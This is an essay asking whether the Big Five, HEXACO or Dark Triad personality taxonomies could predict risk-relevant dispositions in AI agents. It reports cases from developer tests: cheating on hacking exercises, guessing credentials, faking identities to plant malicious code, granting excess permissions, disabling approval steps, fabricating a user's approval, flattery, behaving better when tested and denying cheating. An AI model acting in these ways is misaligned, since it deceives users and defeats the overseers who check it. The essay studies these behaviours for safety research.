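# Which human personality taxonomy, if any, captures the dispositions that matter for AI safety

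## Personality taxonomies and the AI dispositions at issue

A personality taxonomy is a scheme for describing how people differ using a small set of traits. Psychologists who study lying, exploitation and rule-breaking mostly use one of three. The Big Five consists of Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. HEXACO has six factors, including Honesty-Humility, which has no direct counterpart in the Big Five. The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, at levels found in the general population. Researchers now apply all three to AI models, including AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Such an agent can cheat on its task, deceive the person it works for, or exploit someone else. Which taxonomy, if any, would help people predict this behavior?

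Developers want an answer because their tests miss some concerning behaviours. In writing about cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, the AI developer Anthropic conceded that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release remains challenging. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes agents that took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, but if its behaviour in a few situations revealed a stable character, a short test could indicate how it would behave in the rest.

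### Traits, words and factors

A trait, or disposition, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across comparable situations. Someone who lies once may not have a disposition to lie, but someone who keeps lying to customers, to friends and on tax forms does. Ascribing a trait therefore means predicting behaviour in one situation from behaviour in another. Cawley (2026) covered a report on cheating by AI agents under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which is a trait inference from low stakes to high ones. The inference could be wrong, since many people pad an expense claim and never embezzle anything.

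AI models seem to have some tendencies that carry over in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its published account of how it tested the models, describes training tasks that showed the model a login screen without giving it a password and inadvertently rewarded guessing. Anthropic's researchers then built a test from environments without this flaw, and every production Claude model they ran still tried to guess credentials in every trial. This is a disposition in the sense above, but a very narrow one, and the result does not show whether a model that guesses passwords is also more likely to lie.

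Psychologists faced a similar gap between narrow habits and broad character, and many of them began with the words people use to describe each other. The lexical hypothesis is the idea that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most, and that the most important differences tend to have a single word each. People need to tell one another who is stingy and who keeps promises, so their language accumulates terms for these distinctions. Researchers collected the terms, merged the synonyms, asked many people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on each word, and looked for words whose ratings rise and fall together.

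The Big Five came out of this work, mostly from studies in English. HEXACO came out of later lexical studies in several European and Asian languages, which used different rules for choosing adjectives. Psychologists created the Dark Triad by grouping three unpleasant personality types that others had already described separately, not by using the lexical approach. It therefore covers only part of personality in more detail, whereas the Big Five and HEXACO attempt to cover all of it.

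The statistical tool for finding words that go together is factor analysis. It starts from correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two ratings rise together in perfect proportion, 0 when neither gives any linear information about the other, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose several hundred people rate a colleague on four adjectives, with these (invented) results:

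| | honest | fair | tidy | punctual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| fair | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| tidy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| punctual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Two pairs are already visible in the table. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that researchers often use for the same purpose, finds them by arithmetic. It replaces the four ratings with four new variables, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first carries as much of the variation as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each adjective contributes one unit of variance, for a total of four. The new variables carry 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4 units, which are the eigenvalues of the table. An analyst would normally drop the last two because each carries less variance than a single adjective. The first two together explain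 3.2 of the 4 units, or 80% of the variance.

The data do not determine what the two factors mean. In the raw solution, all four adjectives have a correlation, or loading, of 0.67 with the first factor, which looks like general good conduct. The second factor contrasts honest and fair people with tidy and punctual ones. But the analyst can also rotate the solution, which turns the axes without moving the data. "Honest" and "fair" then load at 0.89 on one factor and 0.06 on the other, and the loadings are reversed for "tidy" and "punctual". Now there seem to be two traits, integrity and orderliness, and no general one. Both solutions reproduce the table equally well. Part of the disagreement between the Big Five and HEXACO is about rotation, since HEXACO redistributes much of what Big Five researchers classify as Agreeableness and Neuroticism.

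Real data are much messier. Gnisci, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of an instrument to measure personality in adolescence*, gave 384 statements to 714 Italian schoolchildren, kept 190 of them, and found the six HEXACO factors, which explained only 28.1% of the variance in answers to single statements. When the researchers summed the statements into 24 facets, the narrower traits within each factor, the figure rose to 66.1%, because adding eight answers together cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. The four facets of Honesty-Humility (sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty) had loadings of 0.69 to 0.78 on their common factor. The structure is clean partly because the team had chosen statements in part for correlating with the right factor and not with the others. That is ordinary practice in questionnaire design, but it makes a clean factor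 structure weaker evidence about human nature than it looks.

Factor analysis can also only find dimensions in the traits researchers choose to measure, which matters a good deal when the subject is not human. If researchers leave out "tidy" and "punctual", orderliness disappears from the results, however much people differ in it.

### Correlations, odds ratios and incremental validity

A correlation of 0.30 between a trait and a behaviour is a respectable result in personality research, but the trait explains only 9% of the variance in the behaviour (0.30 squared). The rest comes from other sources, including the situation and measurement error. A trait with that correlation is useful for comparing groups but poor at singling out individuals.

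When an outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether somebody cheated, researchers often report an odds ratio. If 20 of 100 people with low scores on a trait cheat, and 40 of 100 people with high scores do, the odds of cheating are 20 to 80 (0.25) in the first group and 40 to 60 (0.67) in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The probability of cheating is only twice as high in the second group, so reading the odds ratio as a multiple of the risk exaggerates the difference when the behaviour is common.

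Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a prediction when added to measures already in use. If the Big Five explain 10% of the variance in theft at work, and adding Honesty-Humility raises this to 14%, the incremental validity of Honesty-Humility is four percentage points. This number depends heavily on how well the researchers measured the Big Five. A questionnaire with two items per trait measures each trait poorly, so some of the apparent gain may be variance that a longer Big Five questionnaire would also have explained.

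### The risk-relevant dispositions of AI agents

A disposition is risk-relevant if it could lead an AI system to cause serious harm. Developers now look for such dispositions systematically. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model probes another in about 4,100 sessions, and a third model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts misbehaviour in coding work into 11 categories, up from 6. The lists differ in detail, but seven dispositions account for most of what developers and outside evaluators worry about.

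- Cheating on tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was stuck on extremely hard hacking exercises and attacked the surrounding test infrastructure, where researchers had planted a copy of the answer.
- Deception and omission. In another of OpenAI's tests the search tool is out of order, and a model fails if it answers a question that needs a search without mentioning this.
- Exploiting people. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that its developers would trust it and accept malicious code.
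- Seeking power or resources. A user asked Astra for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission across three connected systems and switched off the approval step.
- Resisting oversight. Claude Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion, and, as Anthropic found in its internal monitoring, supplied a quotation from the user that the user had never written.
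- Flattering users. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, which would include calling a user's plainly unworkable business plan brilliant.
- Behaving differently when tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%.

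Some of these cases have counterparts outside simulation. The institute modelled its exercise on attacks by AI models on real open-source projects. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an agent that faked identities to plant malware.

The seven dispositions also overlap. The invented quotation is both a lie and a way around oversight. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that most of the five models in an earlier British test would not admit to the cheating when asked, so cheating and deception occurred in the same episode. Correlations across models, rather than single episodes, are needed to tell whether the models that cheat more also lie more.

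A model's motives are harder to identify than its behaviour. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness combined with a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Anthropic likewise describes its models' evasions as attempts to finish the user's task rather than pursue goals of their own. But these evasions are not simply innocent mistakes, since Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's internal activity showed awareness that some reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. The nearest human case may be an employee who forges a manager's signature to meet a deadline. A taxonomy that attributes wrongdoing to selfishness could miss this person, who is not obviously greedy or callous.

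The last item on the list differs from the rest because it can distort the measurement of all the others. If a model cheats less when it detects a test, its test score is a poor guide to how it behaves in real work. There is little evidence on how large this problem is. peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment, calls the findings very tentative, and got almost no effect from the same added line on the previous model, Fable 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being in a test shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but objects that the company says little about the direction or size of the change. Human respondents also polish their answers on personality questionnaires, but they seldom have such good means of telling when the assessment is over.

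### Three tests for a taxonomy

A human taxonomy would have to pass three tests to help anticipate these behaviours. Questionnaire designers already treat similar checks as separate. Gnisci and colleagues, for example, examined whether their questionnaire's statements covered the intended traits, whether the statements formed the expected factors, and whether those factors stayed the same across groups of pupils.

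The first test is whether the taxonomy has a place for each of the seven dispositions. Sincerity and fairness, two facets of Honesty-Humility, are clearly related to deception and cheating. A tendency to bypass an approval step, or to act differently when observed, is harder to place in any taxonomy built from ratings of people.

The second test is whether a model's scores predict its behaviour. A language model will fill in any questionnaire, and its answers may reflect only how it has learned to talk about itself. Anthropic's audit measures how well a model's self-descriptions match its behaviour, and separately measures whether the model behaves similarly when the same scenario is run again.

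The third test is structure, meaning whether traits that correlate in people also correlate in AI models. In the invented table, "honest" helps predict "fair" only because the two correlate at 0.60 among the people in the sample. Training could break that link in AI models by suppressing one behaviour but not the other. Compared with its predecessors, Claude Mythos 5.1 less often claims falsely to have completed a task, but it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are untrue when it judges the harm to be low. A single honesty score would hide these opposite changes by averaging them. One model is too few to test this, because factors describe differences across a population, and the population of AI models is small. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI security company Gray Swan publishes its test results, covers 20 models on its cheating benchmark, while the Italian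 study covered 714 schoolchildren. Many of those models also come from the same few developers, who reuse data and training methods between releases, so there are fewer than 20 independent cases.

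## The case for the Big Five

There are too few independent AI models to derive a taxonomy from, so a safety researcher who wants one today has to borrow one that psychologists built for people. The Big Five has the most human data behind it. In 1934 the psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed 1,300 people's ratings on 60 trait adjectives and got five factors, according to *The Structure of Agreeableness* (Replication Index, 2020). Psychologists took several more decades to settle on five. By then Lewis Goldberg had found them in much larger sets of adjectives, and Robert McCrae and Paul Costa had found them in questionnaires, in both self-ratings and peer ratings.

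The Big Five have been replicated widely but not completely. When De Raad and colleagues (2010) compared 14 trait taxonomies from different languages, only Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness replicated in full. This matters less for the study of misconduct, because Agreeableness and Conscientiousness account for most of the Big Five's ability to predict it.

The factors also have a long record of predicting outcomes outside the questionnaire. The University of Minnesota's *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes* describes a review of more than 100 years of research, covering 175 work variables, in which Conscientiousness predicted success at work better than any other personality trait. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (Wilmot and Ones, 2022) summarises 142 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) with more than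 1.9 million participants. Agreeableness had effects in the desirable direction for 93% of the variables, but the average correlation was only 0.16, which explains under 3% of the variance, so the trait predicts outcomes consistently but usually weakly.

Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, in *Clusters of General Counterproductive Behavior and Associated Personality Profiles* (2026), examined how Big Five scores predict bad behaviour, using 62 variables related to behaviour such as theft, aggression and dishonesty, and data from more than 850,000 participants. Most of the predictive power came from the pattern of people's five scores, meaning which were high relative to the others, and less came from how high the scores were overall. A proponent of the Big Five can take this as a reason to measure the whole profile, since a scale for a single bad trait can't show this pattern.

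Proponents also value the Big Five as a common scale. By the early 1990s psychologists had produced measures of hundreds of traits, many of them near-duplicates. Assuming that two traits differ because they have different names is known as the jangle fallacy. Researchers can catch it by measuring a supposedly new trait alongside the five factors and checking whether its correlations with them match those of a trait that already has a name. AI developers, who each write their own list of misbehaviours, could use a similar check.

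### Five factors and ten aspects

Each of the five factors is broad enough to hide differences that matter. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, in *Between Facets and Domains* (2007), looked for the main divisions inside them, using 75 facet scales from two long questionnaires that 481 American adults had completed. They first checked all 75 scales together. The first five eigenvalues ran from 15.2 down to 5.0, and the sixth was only 1.7, a steep drop in just the right place. (The drop is partly built in, since both questionnaires divide personality into the Big Five to begin with.) Within each factor they then found two "aspects", which are broader than facets. Their own 100-statement questionnaire measures all ten:

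| Factor | Aspects | A statement for each |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Intellect; openness | "Like to solve complex problems"; "Believe in the importance of art" |
| Conscientiousness | Industriousness; orderliness | "Finish what I start"; "Keep things tidy" |
| Extraversion | Enthusiasm; assertiveness | "Make friends easily"; "Take charge" |
| Agreeableness | Compassion; politeness | "Sympathize with others' feelings"; "Take advantage of others" (reversed) |
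| Neuroticism | Volatility; withdrawal | "Get angry easily"; "Worry about things" |

The split in Agreeableness matters most here. To decide how many aspects the trait has, the team removed principal components from its 15 scales one at a time and checked how strongly the scales still correlated with each other. The average squared correlation fell from 0.175 to 0.044 after one component and to 0.028 after two, then rose to 0.031 after three. A rise suggests that the scales have no more shared variation to remove, so the team settled on two aspects.

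Compassion is emotional concern for other people. Politeness is a more reasoned respect for their needs and wants. It goes well beyond manners and includes not exploiting people. The two correlate at 0.54, which is low enough that someone can be moved by a friend's troubles and still cheat him.

The most widely used Big Five questionnaire, the Revised NEO Personality Inventory (NEO for short), has 240 statements and divides Agreeableness into six facets. DeYoung and colleagues found these loadings on the two aspects:

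| NEO facet | Compassion | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Tender-mindedness | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Trust | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Compliance | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Straightforwardness | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Modesty | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Straightforwardness means being frank rather than manipulative, and modesty means not thinking oneself superior. These two NEO facets are the closest to what a safety researcher would want to know about a model's honesty, and both belong more to politeness than to compassion. They also overlap with Honesty-Humility, which is a separate factor in HEXACO but which DeYoung and colleagues suggest may be an aspect of Agreeableness.

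### Dark traits as antagonism

Donald Lynam, Joshua Miller, Colin Vize and their colleagues argue that the Big Five already covers most of what psychologists study as dark personality. Their argument centres on antagonism, the low end of Agreeableness. In *The basic trait of Antagonism*, Lynam and Miller (2019) describe it as a mixture of immorality, combativeness, grandiosity, callousness and distrust. They place it at the core of psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder, and report that it is often the trait most strongly correlated with antisocial behaviour, aggression and substance use.

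The Big Five accounts for psychopathy better than for narcissism. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Redundancy and Relative Importance of the Dark Triad* (O'Boyle et al., 2015) combined 310 samples and found that the five-factor model explained 88% of the variance in psychopathy but only 42% in narcissism. Psychopathy was consistently associated with two facets, straightforwardness and deliberation. Deliberation, the habit of thinking before acting, belongs to Conscientiousness, which is why the antagonism account adds low Conscientiousness for some dark traits.

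*Climbing the Dark Ladder*, a study of the Dark Triad and social status, divides each dark trait into parts. All three traits have an antagonistic part and a part that resembles assertive Extraversion. Psychopathy also includes disinhibition, whereas Machiavellianism includes planfulness. Someone who starts bar fights and someone who spends a year preparing a fraud are both antagonistic, but only the second is organised. The way GPT-6 Astra won developers' trust in the British simulation looks more like the fraud.

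Researchers have had trouble measuring the organised kind separately. In a meta-analysis, Vize and colleagues (2018) found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy had largely the same correlates, while narcissism differed from both. They suggested that much of the literature on Machiavellianism may be about a form of psychopathy.

In *Examining the conceptual and empirical distinctiveness of Agreeableness and "dark" personality items*, Vize, Miller and Lynam (2020) compared Agreeableness with the dark factor, or D, which other psychologists had proposed as the common core of all dark traits. The latent correlation between the two, which corrects for measurement error, was −0.90, and their patterns of correlations with other variables were almost exactly opposite. They concluded that D is antagonism (low Agreeableness) under another name, an example of the jangle fallacy.

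If they are right, a safety researcher gains little from a separate questionnaire on dark traits. One direct comparison supports this view. *Comparing models of counterproductive workplace behaviors* (DeShong et al., 2015) found that the Big Five predicted workplace misconduct better than the Dark Triad did, and that the most economical model needed only Agreeableness and Conscientiousness.

### What the Big Five offers AI safety

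Most psychometric work on language models, including the testing framework of Serapio-García and colleagues, uses the Big Five. A researcher who measures a new model on the same factors can compare it with earlier models and with people, which would be much harder with a custom scale. Being able to compare the scores makes them easier to check, though not necessarily valid.

A second advantage of the Big Five is that it includes Conscientiousness, which is relevant to serious failures that involve no dishonesty. An agent might delete the wrong folder because it did not check the path, or abandon a long task halfway through. Two statements from the industriousness scale, "Mess things up" and "Don't put my mind on the task at hand", describe this kind of failure fairly well, and a scale for dark traits could miss it. In research on people, Wilmot and colleagues list low effort and accidents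 separately from cheating and deception, and 76% of their lay raters classed deception in academic work as maladaptive, against 55% for low effort. The difference in blame matters less for AI systems, because an agent that wipes a database by accident does the same damage as one that wipes it on purpose.

Conscientiousness fits less well when the problem is too much effort. An overeager agent of the kind OpenAI describes would probably agree strongly with "Finish what I start". Costa, McCrae and Dye, whom DeYoung and colleagues cite, described Conscientiousness as having both a proactive side, such as the need for achievement, and an inhibitive side, such as caution and moral scruple. An agent that guesses a password to complete its task is high on the proactive side and low on the inhibitive side, so its total score could look ordinary.

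Agreeableness is similarly complicated, because cheating and exploitation belong at its low end, but sycophancy seems to belong at the high end, along with compliance and reluctance to impose on others. Training a model only for higher Agreeableness might reduce exploitation but increase flattery.

### The dependence on the Agreeableness scale

The main weakness of the Big Five is that its shorter questionnaires contain little about deceit, greed or entitlement. The nine Agreeableness statements in the Big Five Inventory, a popular short measure, cover topics such as helpfulness, forgiveness, quarrels and rudeness, but not lying, money or special treatment. Only three of the ten politeness statements that DeYoung and colleagues chose come close: taking advantage of others, being out for personal gain, and believing oneself better than others. A model that constantly lies to its user could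 still truthfully deny that it insults people or loves a good fight.

The choice of scale therefore changes the results. The correlation of −0.90 from Vize, Miller and Lynam implies 81% shared variance, but a study reviewed in *Testing the equivalence of the aversive core of personality* (Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues, 2024) combined five established Agreeableness scales and found that they shared only about 40% of their variance with D. D also improved predictions of several outcomes, including dishonest behaviour, after the researchers controlled for Agreeableness.

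Defenders of the Big Five attribute the lower figure to incomplete measurement. Vize, Miller and Lynam argued that the five scales may have missed important parts of Agreeableness, particularly modesty and straightforwardness. Their own measure used 104 statements from a wide range of questionnaires. DeYoung and colleagues had already answered the related objection that the NEO is unusual among Big Five questionnaires in measuring these traits. The second questionnaire in their study has a morality facet, which loaded at 0.67 on politeness, the same as straightforwardness.

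This is a good answer to the charge that the Big Five has no room for honesty, but a weaker one to the charge that the scale has been stretched, because the 104 statements include some from HEXACO's Honesty-Humility scale. Horsten and colleagues object that the result is no longer Big Five Agreeableness. The five factors are supposed to be largely independent, yet the broad measure correlated at 0.57 with Conscientiousness. They call this a jingle fallacy, which is the reverse of a jangle fallacy and means using one name for two different things.

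They also gave the same 104 statements, with a 70-statement measure of D, to a German sample of 1,156 people, and found only 35% shared variance. Both teams used the same Agreeableness statements, so those cannot explain the gap between 35% and 81%, but translation or the statistical models might. Both teams registered their plans in advance, and both had a stake in the answer. Morten Moshagen, who led the work that introduced D, was on the German team. Even 35% shared variance corresponds to a correlation of about −0.59, which is strong for personality research. Agreeableness clearly covers a large part of dark personality, but whether it covers nearly all of it is unsettled.

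In *Beyond low Agreeableness*, a study of 3,396 people, Scholz and colleagues (2022) found that Big Five Agreeableness was most strongly tied to the emotional side of antagonism, and Honesty-Humility to the behavioural side. Developers have trained language models to sound warm, so a model that behaves badly could still get a reassuring score on a scale that emphasises emotion.

The evidence base also supports this defence less than its size suggests. Only eight of the 46 meta-analyses that Wilmot and colleagues drew on reported results for facets. The very large samples are therefore mostly evidence about broad Agreeableness, while the Big Five's claim to cover deceit rests on straightforwardness, modesty and politeness. Researchers who study people often use short questionnaires because respondents get tired and have to be paid. They could give a language model all 240 NEO statements at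 little cost, and report politeness and compassion separately.

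## The case for HEXACO and its Honesty-Humility factor

Supporters of HEXACO think honesty deserves its own factor, so that researchers do not have to look for it in two facets of a 240-statement questionnaire. They use the same kind of evidence that produced the Big Five, but much of it comes from languages other than English.

### Six factors in seven languages

The Big Five did not replicate perfectly across languages. As Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) recount, independent Italian and Hungarian studies in the 1990s found five-factor solutions in which Agreeableness split into two factors and no factor resembled Intellect, the lexical counterpart of Openness. Researchers working in Korean and French found similar splits. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, then compared studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian,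 Korean and Polish, and found a similar set of six factors in all seven. According to Saucier's *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (2009), many studies that had confirmed the Big Five also produce the six factors if the analyst extracts one more.

Three of the six are close to the Big Five's Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness, although Conscientiousness in these studies had more to do with organisation and discipline than with moral conscience. The larger changes concern Agreeableness and Neuroticism, whose contents HEXACO divides among three factors:

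| Trait | Usual place in the Big Five | Place in HEXACO |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Neuroticism | Agreeableness (low end) |
| Anxiety | Neuroticism | Emotionality |
| Sentimentality | Agreeableness | Emotionality |
| Forgiveness | Agreeableness | Agreeableness |
| Frankness and modesty | Agreeableness, if anywhere | Honesty-Humility |

In the NEO, anger is a facet of Neuroticism, so a man who worries constantly but never loses his temper may get a middling Neuroticism score. HEXACO places anger at the low end of Agreeableness instead, so he would score high on both Emotionality and Agreeableness. Fear and anger do seem to be separate traits. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, who developed HEXACO, found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.10 between fearfulness and patience in three samples. Along with fear and anxiety, Emotionality includes sentimentality, meaning strong emotional attachment to other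 people. Without anger, the factor no longer sounds like a disorder, which is why Ashton et al. (2007) prefer the name "Emotionality" to "Neuroticism".

### The four facets of Honesty-Humility

Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, divide each factor into four facets. The facets of Honesty-Humility are narrower than their names suggest.

Sincerity means not manipulating people. Low scorers flatter others or pretend to like them to get favours, and a typical item has respondents rate whether they would pretend in this way. Sincerity is narrower than general truthfulness, so a blunt person could score high on it and still lie about his age.

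HEXACO classifies flattery differently from the Big Five, where sycophancy looked like an excess of Agreeableness. In HEXACO, flattering someone for gain is low sincerity, a facet of Honesty-Humility, while going along with unreasonable suggestions is high flexibility, a facet of Agreeableness. Anthropic's definition of sycophancy covers both, but a developer using HEXACO would have a reason to score them separately, because a model could stop praising bad work and still give in whenever a user pushed back.

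Fairness means avoiding fraud and corruption. Low scorers are willing to gain by cheating or stealing. In one item, respondents rate how willing they would be to steal a million dollars if they knew they would never get caught. Fairness is the facet closest to an AI cheating on tasks, and this item covers the case that worries developers, where nobody will find out.

Greed avoidance is a lack of interest in wealth, luxury and status. Respondents rate, for example, how much having a lot of money matters to them. Greed avoidance is the most internally consistent facet in the 100-statement version of the questionnaire, with reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.83 in two samples, according to Heckman (2022), where 1 would mean no measurement error. It is also the hardest facet to apply to a language model, which has no use for luxuries, though an agent that gives its helper every available permission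 behaves a little like a greedy person.

Modest people see themselves as ordinary, with no claim to special treatment. People who score low on modesty feel entitled to privileges that others do not have, and would agree that they deserve more respect than the average person. The nearest AI counterpart may be an agent that exempts itself from a rule that requires it to get approval, but it could do this without feeling superior.

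HEXACO also helps with the overeager agent, which works hard but has few scruples and so could get an ordinary score on a Conscientiousness scale that combines the two. HEXACO puts hard work under Conscientiousness and the refusal to cheat under Honesty-Humility, so an employee who forges a signature to meet a deadline could score high on the first and low on the second. This solves only part of the problem, because caution stays in Conscientiousness along with hard work, and a reckless but hardworking agent could still get an average score there.

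### Active and reactive cooperation

The theory behind these factors starts from reciprocal altruism, in which people help others who may later help them. There are two easy ways to ruin such a relationship. One is to exploit a partner who trusts you, and the other is to retaliate over every slight. Ashton and Lee (2007), in *Empirical, Theoretical, and Practical Advantages of the HEXACO Model of Personality Structure*, connect Honesty-Humility with the first and Agreeableness with the second. The *Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences* quotes their definition of Honesty-Humility, which includes cooperating "even when one might exploit others without suffering retaliation". Psychologists call this active cooperation. Reactive cooperation means continuing to cooperate with someone who has treated you badly. (Emotionality belongs to a different part of the theory, about altruism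 towards relatives.)

Two laboratory games separate these tendencies. In the dictator game, one player divides ten points and the other has to take the rest. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. A dictator who gives away four points is cooperating actively, because he could have kept all ten at no risk. A responder who accepts two points out of ten is cooperating reactively, because if he refused, he would lose two points but the stingy proposer would lose eight.

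Hilbig, Zettler and colleagues (2013), in *It takes two*, tested 410 people and found, as the theory predicts, that Honesty-Humility but not Agreeableness predicted how much people gave in the dictator game, while Agreeableness but not Honesty-Humility predicted whether they put up with unfair offers. Giving in the dictator game is a fairly clean measure of exploitation because the recipient cannot exploit the dictator. In many other games, a player may refuse to cooperate either to exploit others or for fear of being exploited, as Hilbig, Kieslich and colleagues note in *Lead us (not) into temptation*.

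A smaller study, Hilbig and Zettler's (2009) *Pillars of cooperation*, provides the closest human parallel to an unwatched AI agent. It compared how 134 people divided a sum in the dictator and ultimatum games. People low in Honesty-Humility made more selfish decisions and became fairer only when the recipient could punish them, while people high in it tended to choose a fairer split in both games. Subtracting someone's dictator offer from their ultimatum offer gives a rough measure of how much their fairness depends on the threat of punishment. For a player who gives one point as a dictator but offers five in the ultimatum game, the difference is four points.

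Safety researchers can do the same subtraction by running an agent on a task with and without a sign that somebody is checking. This is roughly what peralice did with the added line about a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 behaved much as the low scorers did, taking far fewer shortcuts when the line was there. The parallel is imperfect, because a model may avoid shortcuts in a benchmark because it has learned that benchmarks forbid them, without anticipating any penalty. But developers want good conduct that does not depend on the risk of getting caught, which is close to the definition of Honesty-Humility, and no Big Five factor centres on it.

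The theory leaves out some kinds of cooperation. Bartosch and Mischkowski (2023), in *The Importance of Reciprocity*, studied people who cooperate on condition that others do, and did not find the relation to active and reactive cooperation that they had expected. Honesty-Humility is also mostly about not harming others, so a person who scores high on it may still do little to help someone whom others have harmed. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) let 170 people spend their own points to compensate the victim of a stingy player in a dictator game. The total they spent correlated at 0.27 with compassion, the emotional aspect of Big Five Agreeableness, and at only 0.11 with Honesty-Humility. HEXACO also has no single place for sympathy. Lee and Ashton added a separate altruism facet for it, which loads on Honesty-Humility,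 Emotionality and Agreeableness.

### Five factors or six

In 2020 the *European Journal of Personality* ran a special issue on the dispute between the two models. Ashton and Lee answered each objection they had heard, after disclosing that they earn royalties from non-academic use of their questionnaire. The exchange did not end the argument, and Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020) called the outcome unsatisfactory.

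Many critics would keep honesty within a broad Agreeableness factor, specifically under politeness. Among Zhao and colleagues' 340 participants, politeness and Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.52, which means they shared 27% of their variance. Correcting for the reliabilities of the two scales (0.81 and 0.87) raises the correlation to about 0.62 and the shared variance to about 38%, so the two traits overlap substantially but are far from identical. Honesty-Humility also correlated more strongly than politeness with giving in the dictator game (0.30 against 0.20).

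Defenders of the NEO point out that a longer Big Five questionnaire covers more honesty. Ashton and Lee reply that the NEO's gain on Honesty-Humility is mostly offset by weaker coverage of the HEXACO versions of Agreeableness and Emotionality. They divide the share of Big Five variance that the HEXACO scales explain by the share of HEXACO variance that the Big Five scales explain, then multiply by five. The result would be about 5 if HEXACO added nothing and about 6 if it added a full factor. The NEO came out at 5.69, only slightly better than the 5.74 for the Big Five Inventory in the same sample, even though the Inventory has almost no honesty content. By a similar calculation, all ten aspects of the Big Five together carry only 6.44 HEXACO factors' worth of information.

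Ashton and Lee concede that adding some narrow trait, or even a random variable, to the Big Five could produce a similar figure, so the extra variance matters only if the six factors are the main dimensions of personality. Ashton and Lee rely on the lexical studies to show this, because they regard a language's adjectives as the only set of traits that researchers have not picked to suit their own views.

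DeYoung objects that because people use language mainly for social purposes, it may contain too many words for social behaviour. Ashton and Lee answer that nobody has an independent standard for the right number of such words, and that an excess of them would not explain why the sixth factor is honesty instead of, say, a second kind of Extraversion. The first point is weaker than the second, because without an independent standard nobody can show that the vocabulary is balanced either.

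Other critics suspect that Honesty-Humility is a "bloated specific", meaning a narrow trait that looks like a factor only because researchers measured it with many near-synonyms. If so, its adjectives should have unusually high loadings, but Ashton and Lee report that they do not. They also report that its four facets correlate with each other about as strongly as the facets of other factors do. The factor also covers traits beyond its own adjectives. According to Paulhus and Klaiber (2020), Lee and Ashton found soon after the factor emerged that it subsumed the Dark Triad, whereas attempts to map dark traits onto the five factors proved messy.

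The hardest objection for HEXACO is that even six factors may be too many. De Raad and colleagues' *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) pooled 11 lexical studies, with 7,104 people and 1,993 trait terms, and found only three components common to them: dynamism, affiliation and order. In English, solutions with different numbers of components describe the same ratings at different levels of detail. In *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, the three-component solution resembles that of De Raad and colleagues, a fourth component adds emotional stability, and five components give something like the Big Five.

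Ashton and Lee claim that six is the largest number of factors that replicates widely, and that stopping at fewer discards information. They do not claim that the six are universal, and they suspect that the full set appears mainly in languages with many speakers and a long written tradition. This defence is reasonable, but it makes six a compromise between detail and replication, and someone who cared more about replication could defend three. Bizumic and Monaghan (2020), in *The HEXACO Model*, accepted most of Ashton and Lee's arguments but had doubts about universality.

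Success in lexical studies also does not guarantee a questionnaire that works across cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument whose average scores researchers could safely compare across all cultures. The trait questionnaires with the strongest evidence were the NEO and a 120-statement version of it, both built on the Big Five.

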